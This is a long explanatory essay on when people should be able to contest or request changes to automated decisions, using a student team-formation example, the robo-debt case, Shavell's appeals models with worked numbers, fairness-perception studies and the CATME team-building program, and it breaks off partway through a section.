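# When people should be able to request changes to automated decisions about them

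## What does it mean to request a change to an automated decision?

An automated decision is a choice about a person that software makes, or that someone else makes mainly by following the software's output. Universities use such software to sort students into project teams and to mark essays. Employers use it to assign shifts, and some use it to penalise or dismiss workers. Banks use it to score loan applicants, and welfare agencies use it to look for fraud. People have long argued over such decisions, but software can make thousands of them in an afternoon, often for reasons that neither the person affected nor the person running the program can see.

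The decision subject is the person the decision is about. The decision-maker is the school, employer, company or agency that uses the software and is responsible for the decision. A change request is any request by a decision subject to change an automated decision, whatever the grounds. Examples range from a student pointing out a typing error to a worker saying that a dismissal was unlawful.

### Who decides, and about whom

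The definition of an automated decision has to include more than software acting alone, because in many fields a person must sign off on the result. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which explains the rules for about 97 federal institutions, counts a decision as partly automated even if the system only shows an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation. It excludes programs that only calculate a fee from a published formula or apply an age limit straight from a regulation.

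"Mainly following the output" is a stricter test. Under it, a lecturer who glances at a proposed list of teams and clicks "accept" has passed on an automated decision, but one who discards half the list and starts again has not, although the software still played a part under the Canadian test. The line is blurry, and decision-makers have some reason to exaggerate how independently their staff decide, because the EU's legal right to human review (a fresh look at the decision by a person with the power to change it) applies only to decisions that software makes alone.

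The word "user" is confusing here. In ordinary speech, the user of an app is the person it serves, but the user of this kind of software is usually the teacher who sets up the questionnaire or the manager who opens the rota. The student or worker may never see the screen. EU legislators faced the same problem. The European Commission's *COM Proposal 2021-04-21* (2021), the first draft of the EU's AI Act, defined the "user" as the person or body using a system under its authority, which made the school the user and not the pupil. The final Act uses "deployer" instead. Yesiltuna (2026) points out that EU law had used this word only once before, in a non-binding passage on payment services. The Act's explanatory note on the term, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 13 Deployer*, adds that use of a system "may affect persons other than the deployer".

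Whether someone is a user or a decision subject depends on the decision, not on their job. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes how the Houston school district used a statistical system to evaluate its teachers and end some of their contracts. The district was the user, and the teachers were the decision subjects.

### Five things a person might ask for

An invented case helps distinguish the different requests. A lecturer wants to divide the 120 students on a software course into teams of four, and uses a program like CATME, which forms student teams from a questionnaire. Students enter their timetables, past marks and programming experience. The lecturer has set the program to give every team a shared free evening and at least one experienced programmer. The program puts one student, Ines, in team 14.

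Before the program runs, Ines can use the questionnaire to say which evenings suit her and whether she would like to lead. She is stating preferences, not requesting a change, because no decision exists yet. The lecturer's settings determine how much her preferences count. She can also answer only the questions on the form. If it has no place to say that she looks after her father on Mondays, the program will form the teams as if she did not.

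After the teams are announced, Ines notices that her record lists her as free on Wednesdays, though she had entered Thursdays. She asks the lecturer to correct the data, which may not change her team. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that, when the model itself is sound, wrong data are a ground for overturning a decision if the model would have produced a different one from the right data. It therefore proposes letting people try a limited set of alternative inputs, since someone who can see only the error can't tell whether it affected the decision.

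Suppose instead that the record is right but team 14 has no experienced programmer. Ines can then appeal, which means asking for a review on the grounds that the decision was wrong by the lecturer's own rule.

Or suppose that team 14 satisfies every rule, but Ines would rather be in team 9 with two friends. If she asks to move, she is making a preference request. She is saying that another outcome would suit her better, not that anyone made a mistake. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller observed in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) that someone who says "Give me that!" may be begging or threatening, whereas someone who claims a right to the thing asserts a standard by which others can test the claim. Ines's appeal likewise rests on a rule, so a lecturer who turns it down owes her an answer in terms of that rule. If the lecturer turns down her preference request, the only reason may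 be that moving her would disrupt two teams, and that can be a good answer.

A request based on need is an appeal if the purpose of the decision already covers that need, and a preference request if it does not. If Ines cannot make team 14's Monday meetings because of her father, her request is an appeal, because the lecturer wanted teams that could meet, even though the program applied its rules correctly to the information it had. Freiesleben and colleagues call what the program lacked "overruling evidence", meaning information that the software never took in and that would have reversed the decision if it had. Their example is a student whose professor accuses her of cheating and who produces drafts, handwritten notes or a version history. If Ines instead needs a quiet team because she finds group work exhausting, and the lecturer never set out to provide one, she is making a preference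 request, though with a weightier reason than friendship.

Finally, the lecturer might tell Ines that she would qualify as a team leader next term if she passed a programming test. This is recourse, meaning what a person can change about themselves to get a different decision next time. It doesn't change the present decision. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) collects existing definitions, including one that describes recourse as the ability to get a desired outcome "from a fixed model", without any change to the model itself.

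Researchers often discuss recourse and contestability together, because an explanation of the decision seems useful for both. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) shows why one explanation will rarely serve both purposes. In its example, a model rejects a job applicant named Kenji. He would have got the job with one more year of experience. He would also have got it if he were white. Kenji can use the first fact for recourse, by gaining experience before he applies again. The second gives him grounds to contest the decision and demand that the employer revoke it, and advice on gaining experience would not answer that complaint. Facts of the second kind tend to concern things a person cannot change, so a system built to give useful advice would leave them out.

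### A say in the rules and a say in one case

Ines's requests so far all accept the lecturer's aims. She might also have had a say earlier, when the lecturer was deciding whether teams should balance skills or whether friends could sign up together. Participation in design means that decision subjects help to choose a system's aims, criteria or procedures before it makes decisions about them. An organisation that offers either participation or a way to request changes may feel that it has dealt with both. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises recourse because it usually begins after somebody has fixed the target, such as admission or credit, so the person affected can only ask how to reach it.

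Individual appeals may do little to change a bad rule, as an Australian case shows. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, recount that for four years the government matched welfare payments against tax returns and automatically issued "debts" based on the result, in a scheme that became known as robo-debt. The government sent letters pressing people to prove that they owed nothing, although the law put the burden of proof on the government. Some people appealed to a tribunal and won on grounds that applied to the whole scheme, but the government kept using it. It conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action. Many of those who received a letter had never contested it.

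A say in the rules, by contrast, doesn't correct errors in individual decisions, and a consultation in September would not have caught the one in Ines's timetable. But appeals and consultation can support each other. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the resulting rule changes, so that repeated successful appeals on the same issue become a reason to rewrite the rule. If the Australian government had been required to keep such a register, it would at least have found it harder to treat the tribunal's decisions as isolated cases.

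### The dispute over "contestability"

Contestability, in its plain sense, means that people can effectively challenge the decisions a system makes about them. There is little agreement beyond that. When Lyons and colleagues reviewed 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework, they found no consensus on whether contestability was a principle in its own right or a means to something else, such as accountability. In most of the submissions, contesting a decision meant appealing after it had been made. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, interviewed 14 experts in the regulation and design of AI and found further divisions between going to court and using other channels, and between individual and group challenges.

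Design researchers have tended to use "contestability" broadly. Lyons and colleagues cite the legal scholar Marco Almada, who argued in 2019 for "contestability by design", in which a representative sample of the people with a stake in a system takes part while developers are still building it. This should catch problems early and reduce the need for appeals. On this view, people can contest the data, the choice of model and the decision to use software at all, as well as any single result. In some older work, Lyons and colleagues note in their paper on administrative law, "designing for contestability" meant helping an expert user to question and correct the software's suggestions. A system designed that way could let a lecturer correct its suggestions but still give Ines no way to complain.

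Two papers from 2026 define the idea more narrowly. For Huang and Grote, a decision is contestable when the person affected gets enough information to support a demand that the decision-maker revoke it. They count a review, a correction or a rerun as forms of revocation, and the information only has to show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. They argue for a narrow definition on practical grounds, because the evidence that justifies using a model on a whole population, such as its overall accuracy, differs in kind from the evidence that one rejected applicant needs, and using a single word for both makes organisations more likely to supply the wrong kind.

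That seems right, but the definition leaves out a lot. It places the conduct of the system as a whole under justification instead. It also assumes, for simplicity, that the software decides alone, so it ignores the lecturer who approves the list and the manager who signs the rota. Information is also of little use to someone with nowhere to send it, but Huang and Grote treat the existence of a proper procedure as a background condition. Lyons and colleagues include the procedure in what contestability means.

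Freiesleben and colleagues give a more formal account. Suppose a school wants to catch cheats. Let *y* be 1 if a student cheated and 0 if she did not. The "normatively correct" decision matches *y*, so the school accuses her if she cheated and not otherwise. Since nobody can observe *y*, the "epistemically correct" decision relies on features of her work, *x*. It is to accuse her if the probability of cheating given those features, *p*(*x*), is above a threshold *τ*, which reflects the level of risk the school has accepted. The school's actual decision depends on a model's estimate of *p* and on the recorded features, and either may be wrong. A student can contest the decision if it differs from *y* or from what *p*(*x*) and *τ* warrant.

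Under this definition, she could point to disagreement between models, as well as to wrong data or overruling evidence. Developers could usually have trained many other models that fit the evidence equally well. If 30 out of 100 such models would clear her, the chance that the decision misjudges the evidence is at least about 30%, provided her data are correct and the school has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. A school would find this argument hard to dismiss because it relies only on the school's own aims.

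For the same reason, the definition cannot help a student who objects to those aims. She may think the school should not punish the use of AI in exams, or that its threshold lets through too many false accusations. Freiesleben and colleagues mention both complaints but set them aside. Their scheme also needs a *y*, and no hidden fact about Ines makes team 14 true or false. The formal definition therefore does not apply to her, even though she could clearly have been put there by mistake.

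Real disputes range more widely than either narrow definition allows. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes and found people contesting the design of systems, the settings in which organisations used them, institutional practice and environmental effects, as well as particular outputs. The study selected well-documented, high-impact cases, so it cannot show how common each kind of dispute is. It also limits contestation to explicit demands on an identifiable organisation, which excludes co-design and user feedback. None of these accounts has an obvious place for a preference request like Ines's, because they all start from a challenge and she would just like to be with her friends.

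### How decisions differ

Whether a decision-maker should consider a request depends heavily on the kind of decision, and most obviously on its stakes. A student placed in a dull team loses some enjoyment and perhaps a few marks, while a worker dismissed by software loses an income. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* scores these stakes. Departments answer 65 questions about risk, and the total places the system on one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact. Higher levels require stricter safeguards.

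The Canadian score also takes account of how long a decision lasts and whether anyone can undo it. A decision can become harder to undo over time. The lecturer can move Ines in the first week with little disruption, but by the eighth week team 14 will have built half its project around her. An employer can't undo a shift that a worker has already worked, but can compensate the worker or assign better shifts next month.

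Decisions also differ in whether they have a right answer. A student either cheated or did not, and a reviewer can look for evidence of which. An essay mark is less clear-cut, since two competent examiners can apply the same standard and give different marks. When students are assigned to teams, a reviewer can check whether the lecturer followed the rules, but beyond that can only weigh people's wishes.

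Decisions also differ in how changing them affects other people. If the school withdraws a false accusation of cheating, no other student is worse off. If Ines moves from team 14 to team 9, team 14 will be one short, and team 9 will have five members unless somebody leaves. Fuller called such problems "polycentric" and compared them to a spider web, where a pull on one strand shifts the tension in all the others. One of his examples, much like Ines's case, was assigning football players to positions, where putting Jones in at quarterback affects the other players differently from putting him at left end. He thought such problems could not be settled by hearing evidence and argument from each person affected, because who is affected changes with every possible answer. He thought they could be settled only by a manager's direction or by agreement between the parties. For Ines, that means a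 lecturer willing to rearrange the teams or a student in team 9 willing to swap.

Fuller added that this is a matter of degree, and that nearly every dispute is web-like to some extent. Even correcting Ines's timetable could move a dozen other students if the lecturer does it by rerunning the program.

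## What is gained by letting people ask for changes?

Someone has to read, check and answer each change request, and granting one may disrupt things for people who didn't ask for a change. A lecturer with 120 students could reasonably announce that the teams a program assigned are final. People who think she should hear requests anyway give four reasons: students have information that the software lacks, a review can correct errors, an institution owes an answer to the people it makes decisions about, and requests reveal where a system is failing. All four have some merit, but each depends on how well the institution handles requests.

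### Facts missing from the record

Software works from a record, which may be wrong in ways that nobody in the office can see. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) advises the US government on automated decisions about individuals and lists the ways such decisions go wrong. Developers may train a system on inaccurate data or write rules that don't match the law. An official may misread a recommendation. The data about the individual may also be inaccurate, incomplete or irrelevant, and the person affected is better placed than any expert to notice this. For example, Ines knows which evenings she is free, but the lecturer has only the form to go on.

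*The Right to Contestation* (Collins, Redström and Rozendaal, 2024) reports that officials in Australia's robo-debt scheme calculated many debts from averaged income, without properly assessing what the person had earned in the period concerned. Suppose a man earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half. His income for the year is $26,000, or an average of $1,000 a fortnight. Software that spreads it evenly will show him earning $1,000 in fortnights when he earned nothing, so he seems to have claimed money he wasn't entitled to. He could settle the matter in minutes by showing his payslips.

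But then the government should have looked at the payslips before it sent the letter. If a fact matters to a decision, fairness seems to require asking everyone for it, rather than waiting for more confident people to volunteer it. A lecturer who moves Ines because she mentioned her father treats her better than a classmate who has the same duties but kept quiet. A right to reply can also become an excuse for careless decisions, since the decision-maker can say that people had a chance to object.

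This is a good argument for better forms, which should ask for the facts that anyone could foresee needing. Requests are still necessary because nobody can foresee everything. A form designed to cover everything would have to ask 120 students about their health, families and religion to find the three answers that affect a team. With requests, the lecturer learns a private fact only from the person it concerns, and only when it matters. She can also add a question about caring duties next term, so that the next student in Ines's position needn't speak up. Some people will invent facts, so the weight she gives a claim should depend on how easily she can check it.

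### Correctability, and the risk of new errors

Procedural justice is the fairness of how someone reaches a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the result. In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal set out several rules by which people judge it. They expect a procedure to be consistent, unbiased, accurate and ethical, and to include a way of getting a bad decision changed, which Leventhal called correctability. According to the summary of his work by Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020) in *Fair and Responsible AI*, how the review operates matters as well as whether it exists. People think it less fair if the original decision-maker reviews her own decision than if somebody new does, and they think poorly of procedures that are slow and expensive.

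Leventhal's rule concerns what people regard as fair, and a procedure can satisfy it while making decisions worse. Reviewers get tired, and some give in to whoever argues longest. A decent system gets most decisions right, and each review of a correct decision risks replacing it with a wrong one. If the software is wrong in one case out of ten and a reviewer is wrong in one out of five, it is not clear why the reviewer should be involved.

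Writing about courts, the economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) that an appeals process makes use of what the losing side knows about mistakes. The reviewer sees the decisions that somebody thought worth challenging rather than a random sample, and in the right conditions most of these will be wrong.

### Shavell's model with numbers

In the model, a person appeals if the chance of winning multiplied by the gain from winning exceeds the cost of appealing. A competent reviewer overturns wrong decisions more often than right ones, so an appeal is worth more to someone who received a wrong decision. In *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, Shavell (1996) states that people appeal all wrong decisions and no right ones if *R*<sub>c</sub> > *c* > *R*<sub>n</sub>, where *R*<sub>c</sub> is the expected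 return from appealing a wrong decision, *R*<sub>n</sub> is the expected return from appealing a right one, and *c* is the cost of appealing.

Suppose a university's software accuses 1,000 students of cheating, and 100 of them are innocent. Getting the accusation withdrawn is worth 100 points to any student, and the time and worry of an appeal are a burden of 20 points. The reviewer clears 80% of the innocent students who appeal and, by mistake, 10% of the guilty ones. Innocent students appeal because their expected benefit of 80 points outweighs the burden, but guilty students don't because they can expect only 10. The university hears 100 appeals and clears 80 innocent students, which reduces the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 20.

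Now suppose that the reviewer clears innocent students as often as before but is easier for guilty students to persuade, so that they win 30% of the time. An appeal is worth 30 to them and still costs 20, so all 900 appeal and 270 are wrongly cleared. Together with the 20 innocent students whose appeals fail, that makes 290 wrong decisions, nearly three times as many as if the university had heard no appeals.

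Whether appeals help therefore depends on how accurate the review is, and in particular on how rarely the reviewer overturns correct decisions. With these numbers, a guilty student who appeals breaks even on average if the reviewer overturns 20% of correct decisions. So the number of guilty students who appeal jumps from none at 19% to all of them at 21%, and 189 are wrongly cleared.

| Conditions | Appeals | Successful appeals | Wrong decisions left |
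|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals allowed | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Guilty students win 10% of the time | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Guilty students win 30% of the time | 1,000 | 350 | 290 |
| Guilty students win 10% of the time and appeals are free | 1,000 | 170 | 110 |
| Guilty students would win 10% of the time, but students cannot tell whether the software was wrong about them | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Counting errors this way gives clearing a guilty student the same weight as leaving an innocent one accused, and few universities would agree with that. In the 30% case, appeals clear 80 innocent students and 270 guilty ones. Appeals are still worthwhile if a false accusation is more than about 3.4 times as bad as a missed cheat. The balance would be different for a limited number of scholarships, because every undeserved success takes a place from another student.

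In the model, the cost of appealing helps by deterring guilty students, which is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks appeals should be free. If appeals cost nothing, guilty students will appeal even with a 10% chance of winning. Ninety will get off, and errors will rise from 100 to 110. Shavell points out that a fee can restore the separation of innocent from guilty when too many people appeal, and a subsidy can do so when too few do. If guilty students have a 30% chance of winning, a fee of 15 would raise the cost of appealing to 35, which is more than a guilty student can expect to gain and much less than an innocent one can. A deposit of 20, returned to anyone who wins, would also work. It would cost an innocent student 4 on average and a guilty one 14. But fees and deposits are harder for some people to afford than for others, and a school can usually do better by asking for a stated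 ground and some evidence. An honest student already has her drafts, so she can provide this with little effort.

### What has to be true for the sorting to work

The last row of the table is the most worrying for automated decisions. Shavell assumes that people have some idea whether the decision was wrong. A student knows whether she cheated, but a rejected loan applicant who has seen neither the data nor the criteria may have no idea whether the bank made a mistake. If one refusal in ten is wrong and she cannot tell whether hers is, her chance of winning an appeal is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10%, or 17%. That makes an appeal worth 17, less than its cost of 20, so nobody appeals and all 100 errors stand. A good explanation of the decision would fix this without any change to the review.

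People may also underestimate their chances. In *The Economics of Appeals*, Hylton and Kim (2026) model the decision to appeal and conclude that if people are pessimistic enough, appeals will do little to correct errors or discipline judges. In the example, if innocent students believed they would win only 15% of the time, even an excellent reviewer could never get a case.

Edward Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, thought that appeals could not neatly separate people with good cases from people without. If only wronged people appeal, a reviewer who understands this can skip the evidence and decide for every appellant. But once people notice that every appellant wins, everyone will appeal, and the reviewer will no longer learn anything from an appeal. Shavell replied that judges don't reason this way. The teachers of civil procedure he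 asked agreed that it would be unseemly, and perhaps a ground for reversal, for a judge to give the appeal itself as a reason for a ruling.

This seems an adequate defence of the model for courts, but a lecturer or shift manager has no such legal tradition to restrain her. She may well think that Ines wouldn't complain without a reason, or that another student complains about everything. The argument depends on the link between having a good case and winning, and both thoughts weaken it. An institution that wants the benefits of appeals therefore needs reviewers who judge the case and ignore the reputation of the person bringing it.

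Shavell's argument about cost also needs adjusting for software. He argued that appeals were cheaper than improving trials, because better trials cost more in every case, whereas a higher court hears only some. But a programmer who corrects a faulty formula corrects it for everyone at once. If robo-debt's problem was averaging, the sensible remedy was to stop averaging rather than hear hundreds of thousands of appeals. Appeals are better when the mistakes come from facts that differ from person to person, such as Ines's Mondays, since no change to the code would reveal them.

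The model does not directly cover preference requests, where there is no error for a reviewer to find. Requiring a little effort can still be useful for these requests. If students have to write two sentences and find someone willing to swap, the lecturer will hear mainly from those who care about moving.

### Effects on the first decision

An appeals process can improve even decisions that nobody appeals against. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models a decision-maker who would like to depart from the correct decision but wants to avoid being overruled. Suppose that the right mark for an essay is 60, a harsh marker would like to give 50, and the student minds the trouble of appealing as much as losing 4 marks. The student will appeal against anything below 56, so the marker gives 56. The student doesn't appeal, but the mark is six points closer to the right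 one than it would have been without an appeals process. If appealing becomes easier, the mark moves closer to 60. Random checks can have a similar effect, but only if someone carries some of them out.

In practice, markers cannot predict exactly who will appeal, so some appeals do occur. The bigger limitation is that students don't appeal against marks that are too high. Shavell notes the same problem with social security benefits in the United States, where only the claimant can appeal, so appeals discourage errors against claimants but not overpayments. An institution that relies on appeals from the people it makes decisions about should expect its errors to shift in their favour over time. Random checks complement appeals well because an auditor can find a mark that is too high as easily as one that is too low.

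The threat of appeal may also make the first decision worse. Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, distinguish between decision-makers who mainly fear the embarrassment of reversal and those who mainly care that the final result is right. In slightly simplified notation, let *m* be how much a decision-maker minds an uncorrected error, *z* how much she minds a reversal, and *q* the chance that the appeal corrects the error. Her expected loss from an error is *m* without appeals and (1 − *q*)*m* + *qz* with them. If *m* is 10, *z* is 2 and *q* is 0.8, appeals reduce that loss from 10 to 3.6, and she has less reason to be careful because somebody else will catch most of her mistakes. If *z* is 20, appeals raise the loss to 18, and she takes more care. Their full model also includes the effect of accuracy on crime, and the overall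 result can go either way.

The prospect of appeals can encourage care in automated decisions only through the people who buy and set up the software, because the software itself can't be embarrassed by a mistake. A department that hears its own students' appeals has a reason to choose the settings carefully. The software company may have much less reason to be careful if its customers do all the reviewing. There is also a risk that a manager will approve a system she would otherwise have rejected, reasoning that people can always appeal.

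A strong dislike of being reversed may also lead an unbiased judge to favour whichever side has more resources, as Hübert (2019) shows with a formal model in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*. A head teacher could similarly be tempted to favour a family they expect to send a solicitor's letter over one they expect to stay silent.

These gains have to justify the cost of the reviews, and experience with court appeals suggests that the cost can be high. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, reports that people in the United States file hundreds of thousands of appeals a year and that about three-quarters fail. Appellants pay neither the other side's costs nor the court's, so they have some reason to appeal too often. He proposes letting them choose between a full appeal and a cheaper preliminary review, after which the court either ends the case or hears it in full.

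In his example, a full appeal costs $100,000, a preliminary look costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000. The preliminary look reveals whether the chance of reversal is 10% or 90%. If a case starts with a 25% chance, a full appeal is worth $62,500 on average, which is less than it costs. A preliminary look would find a strong case 18.75% of the time, and a strong case is worth $125,000 after paying for the appeal. The look is therefore worth about $23,400 on average, which is more than it costs. On these figures, people should drop cases with less than about a 23% chance of reversal, ask for a preliminary look if the chance is between 23% and about 69%, and go straight to a full appeal above that.

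No legal system that Shavell examined offers appellants this choice, but a university could easily do so. Someone in the office could compare Ines's record with her original answers in five minutes, and the lecturer would need to reconsider the teams only if the comparison left a doubt.

### Dignity and the duty to answer

In his later account, Shavell gives no value to an appeal that fails, because the original decision stands. If nine hundred guilty students appealed and lost, he would count only the expense of the appeals. Many people would feel this leaves something out. A university that accuses a student of cheating and refuses to hear her side has done something wrong even if she cheated.

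Lyons and colleagues present dignity and autonomy as reasons why democratic societies let people contest decisions that greatly affect their lives. A decision about someone's income or education uses her circumstances for somebody else's purposes. If nobody will explain the decision to her, or listen when she says they have misunderstood her, they are treating her as a file to be processed rather than a person with a view of her own case. She also loses some control over her life, because she can't plan around or argue against a decision she doesn't understand.

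People sometimes want their disagreement on record even if the result stays the same. Lyons and colleagues describe a system for evaluating psychotherapists. Its developers, Tad Hirsch and others, wanted therapists to be able to correct errors and record their disagreement. A manager who sees a low score then also reads the therapist's account of the session, and is less likely to rely on the score alone.

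A sceptic could reply that a hearing is only a formality if it never changes anything. A standard letter thanking Ines for her feedback may insult her more than no reply would, and it costs money that the university could have spent on making better decisions. Making accurate decisions also shows respect, and most people would presumably prefer a correct decision from a machine to a sympathetic conversation about a wrong one.

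This objection is sound against sham procedures, but the argument from dignity condemns those too. If the point is to answer the person, the reply has to address what she said, come from someone who could have decided otherwise, and make sense to her. Landau and colleagues cite the US Supreme Court's decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which required a hearing to suit the abilities and circumstances of the people it was for. Few people could understand a printout of model weights, so it would rarely meet that standard.

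How much the decision-maker owes depends on what is at stake. A worker dismissed by software deserves a proper hearing and full reasons. When Ines asks to join her friends, a one-sentence reason is enough, because it still answers her and treats her wish as something that counted. The argument from dignity therefore supports preference requests modestly, while the argument from error correction hardly supports them. But the argument from dignity gives nobody a right to the outcome they want.

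### What decision-makers can learn

Requests can also help people who never make one. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor the number and nature of challenges to automated decisions, because a high rate may point to a fault that requires redesigning or even abandoning the system. Such monitoring might have caught the problem behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. According to Collins and colleagues, the system led to false accusations of fraud against up to 26,000 people between 2013 and 2019, and it treated a second nationality as one sign of possible fraud. Someone who compared a few hundred complaints could have noticed what the accused parents had in common, which no parent could see from her own case.

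The number of appeals is a poor guide by itself, though. In the cheating example, the software wrongly accused 100 of 1,000 students in every version, yet the university received 0, 100 or 1,000 appeals, depending on the review, the cost and what the students knew. It received none when nobody understood the decision, so a manager who took a lack of appeals as a good sign would have rated that version best. The success rate of appeals can mislead too. It was 80% when appeals worked well and 35% when they did harm, so a manager might take the high rate as proof that the software was terrible and the low rate as reassurance.

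Complaints are also a skewed sample, because they leave out errors in people's favour and come disproportionately from people with the time and confidence to complain. A lecturer who redesigned her questionnaire around last year's requests might mainly benefit the most vocal students.

The institution can reduce these problems by reading the requests as well as counting them. Three complaints that the program swapped Wednesdays and Thursdays are enough to justify checking all 120 records, including those of students who said nothing. Once a complaint has shown that a fault exists, random checks can show how common it is. The institution also needs to be able to reconstruct what happened. Landau and colleagues recommend keeping records of each version of a system, so that the same inputs will give the same result when someone challenges it. Otherwise a reviewer may find that the software now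 gives a different answer and never discover why.

Requests for changes provide evidence of a fault, but, as Australia's robo-debt scheme showed, they can't make a decision-maker look at that evidence or act on it.

### Do people find decisions fairer if they can challenge them?

If Leventhal was right, people should judge an automated decision more favourably when they have a way to change it. Experiments have given mixed results. Lyons and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Min Kyung Lee and others in which an algorithm divided goods among members of a group. Participants thought the outcome was fairer when they had "outcome control", meaning they could correct or appeal the division. They could change the result, which most appeals processes do not guarantee.

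*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on appeals against automated content moderation, the removal or restriction of posts. The experiment compared different forms of appeal and measured whether social media users found the decisions fair, accountable and trustworthy. None of the designs made users think the decisions were fairer.

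The most detailed evidence comes from *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023). Its 267 participants each read one of 24 versions of a story about Kim, a fictional customer whose online loan application a bank had turned down. The versions, assigned at random, differed in four ways. The loan was for a house or a holiday. The software either decided alone or passed cases to an employee when its confidence was low. Kim either received an explanation or did not. Kim also either had no way to contest the decision, could object and add information, or could ask a new person to decide again from the same information. Participants rated their version on scales from −3 to 3.

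The chance to contest clearly affected how fair people thought the procedure was. It accounted for about 14% of the variation in their ratings, leaving aside variation due to the other factors. Explanations improved people's view of the information Kim received but did not significantly raise their overall rating of the procedure. Human oversight of the original decision made no detectable difference, and a further test moderately supported the view that it had no effect. Whether Kim could add information or get a new reviewer also made no significant difference.

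Part of this result is nearly true by definition. The procedural fairness score was the average of seven questions, one of which asked whether the decision could be corrected. The chance to contest affected that answer far more than any other, but participants had just read whether Kim could appeal. But they also gave higher ratings for voice, the sense that Kim could express a view, when Kim could appeal. The average rose from −1.84 with no means of contesting to −0.81 when Kim could add information and −0.65 when a new person would decide. All three averages are negative, so even with an appeal, participants on the whole did not think that Kim had a say. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome were also negative throughout.

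A 2022 experiment by Lyons and others had more encouraging results. Yurrita and colleagues report that its participants preferred a review that accepted new information to the other forms on offer, and explained that it gave them a voice. When they had to make trade-offs, they cared more about the type and speed of the review than about who carried it out. Each participant compared several forms of review, while Yurrita and colleagues showed each person only one. The difference between adding facts and merely getting a second opinion is easier to notice side by side, which may explain why only the Lyons experiment found that it mattered to participants.

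People tend to prefer human reviewers. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests this may be because they expect a human to be easier to influence than an algorithm. In its online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. If the explanation is right, this preference conflicts with Shavell's model, because a reviewer whom people can sway also overturns correct decisions and attracts appeals without merit. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) examines how humans and software share a decision, and whether the decision-maker seems able, well-meaning and honest.

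Ratings of imagined cases can't show whether appeals make decisions more accurate. An appeal process could seem fair in a written scenario even if the reviewer overturned decisions at random. The ratings also don't reliably predict how people will feel about their own cases. Yurrita and colleagues deliberately used a stranger's loan because people judge a procedure more favourably when it gives them what they want, but they acknowledge that participants might have reacted differently to losing a loan themselves. Their participants were also English speakers from richer countries who spent about eight minutes on the study. A bank loan is also a poor guide to decisions about project teams or shift rotas, where granting one person's request can leave a colleague worse off.

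Above all, the participants judged the offer of an appeal without learning how the appeal turned out. They never saw Kim wait six weeks for an answer or receive a form letter. People who make real appeals often fare worse. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Many had trouble finding out how to appeal, and some who did appeal never got a reply.

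## What happens when students ask for a say in how software forms their teams?

Most research on this question concerns one program, CATME (Comprehensive Assessment for Team-Member Effectiveness), and much of it comes from one university, Illinois. *Composing Team Compositions* (Hastings, Ojha and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 22,000 lecturers in 88 countries use the program. Lecturers choose the settings, and students work in the resulting teams, sometimes for a whole term and for a large part of their grade. Students have complained about this arrangement, proposed alternatives and found a way around it.

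### How CATME forms teams

The lecturer chooses criteria from a list of 27, including timetables, past grades, gender, writing skills and preferred leadership role, and can add new ones. CATME turns them into a questionnaire and emails it to the class. Once students have answered, the lecturer gives each criterion a weight from −5 to +5. A positive weight groups students with similar answers, a negative weight mixes students with different answers, and a weight of 0 makes the program ignore the question. Ines's lecturer might give timetables +5, so that teams can meet, and programming experience −4, so that every team has someone who can program.

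*Design and Validation of a Web-Based System for Assigning Members to Teams* (Layton, Loughry and colleagues, 2010) explains how an early version turned these weights into teams. It gave each team a score on every question, multiplied each score by the question's weight and added the results. It first placed students in teams at random. Then it swapped a member of one team with a member of another, and kept the swap only if the lower of the two teams' scores went up. It went through all the possible swaps up to 20 times, then started again from a new random arrangement. It did this 50 times and kept the arrangement whose lowest-scoring team had the highest score. UCSB CS156's *Initial Team Formation*, a guide to a Californian software course, describes the same goal.

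Programmers call this a randomised greedy algorithm. It is greedy because each step takes any immediate improvement, even one that blocks a better arrangement later. Because the starting point is random, two runs on the same answers can produce different teams. The lecturer can accept the first result, run the program again, change the weights or move students by hand. Cavanaugh, Ellis and colleagues, who wrote the original program, expected lecturers to step in when they had information the program lacked, such as that two students would not work well together (*Automating the Process of Assigning Students to Cooperative-Learning Teams*, 2004).

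### What students and lecturers thought of it

In *You Want Me to Work with Who?*, Jahanbakhsh, Fu and colleagues (2017) studied eight computing courses that were using CATME for the first time. Of the 869 students enrolled, 277 completed a survey around the end of term. The researchers also interviewed 13 lecturers who used CATME in other courses.

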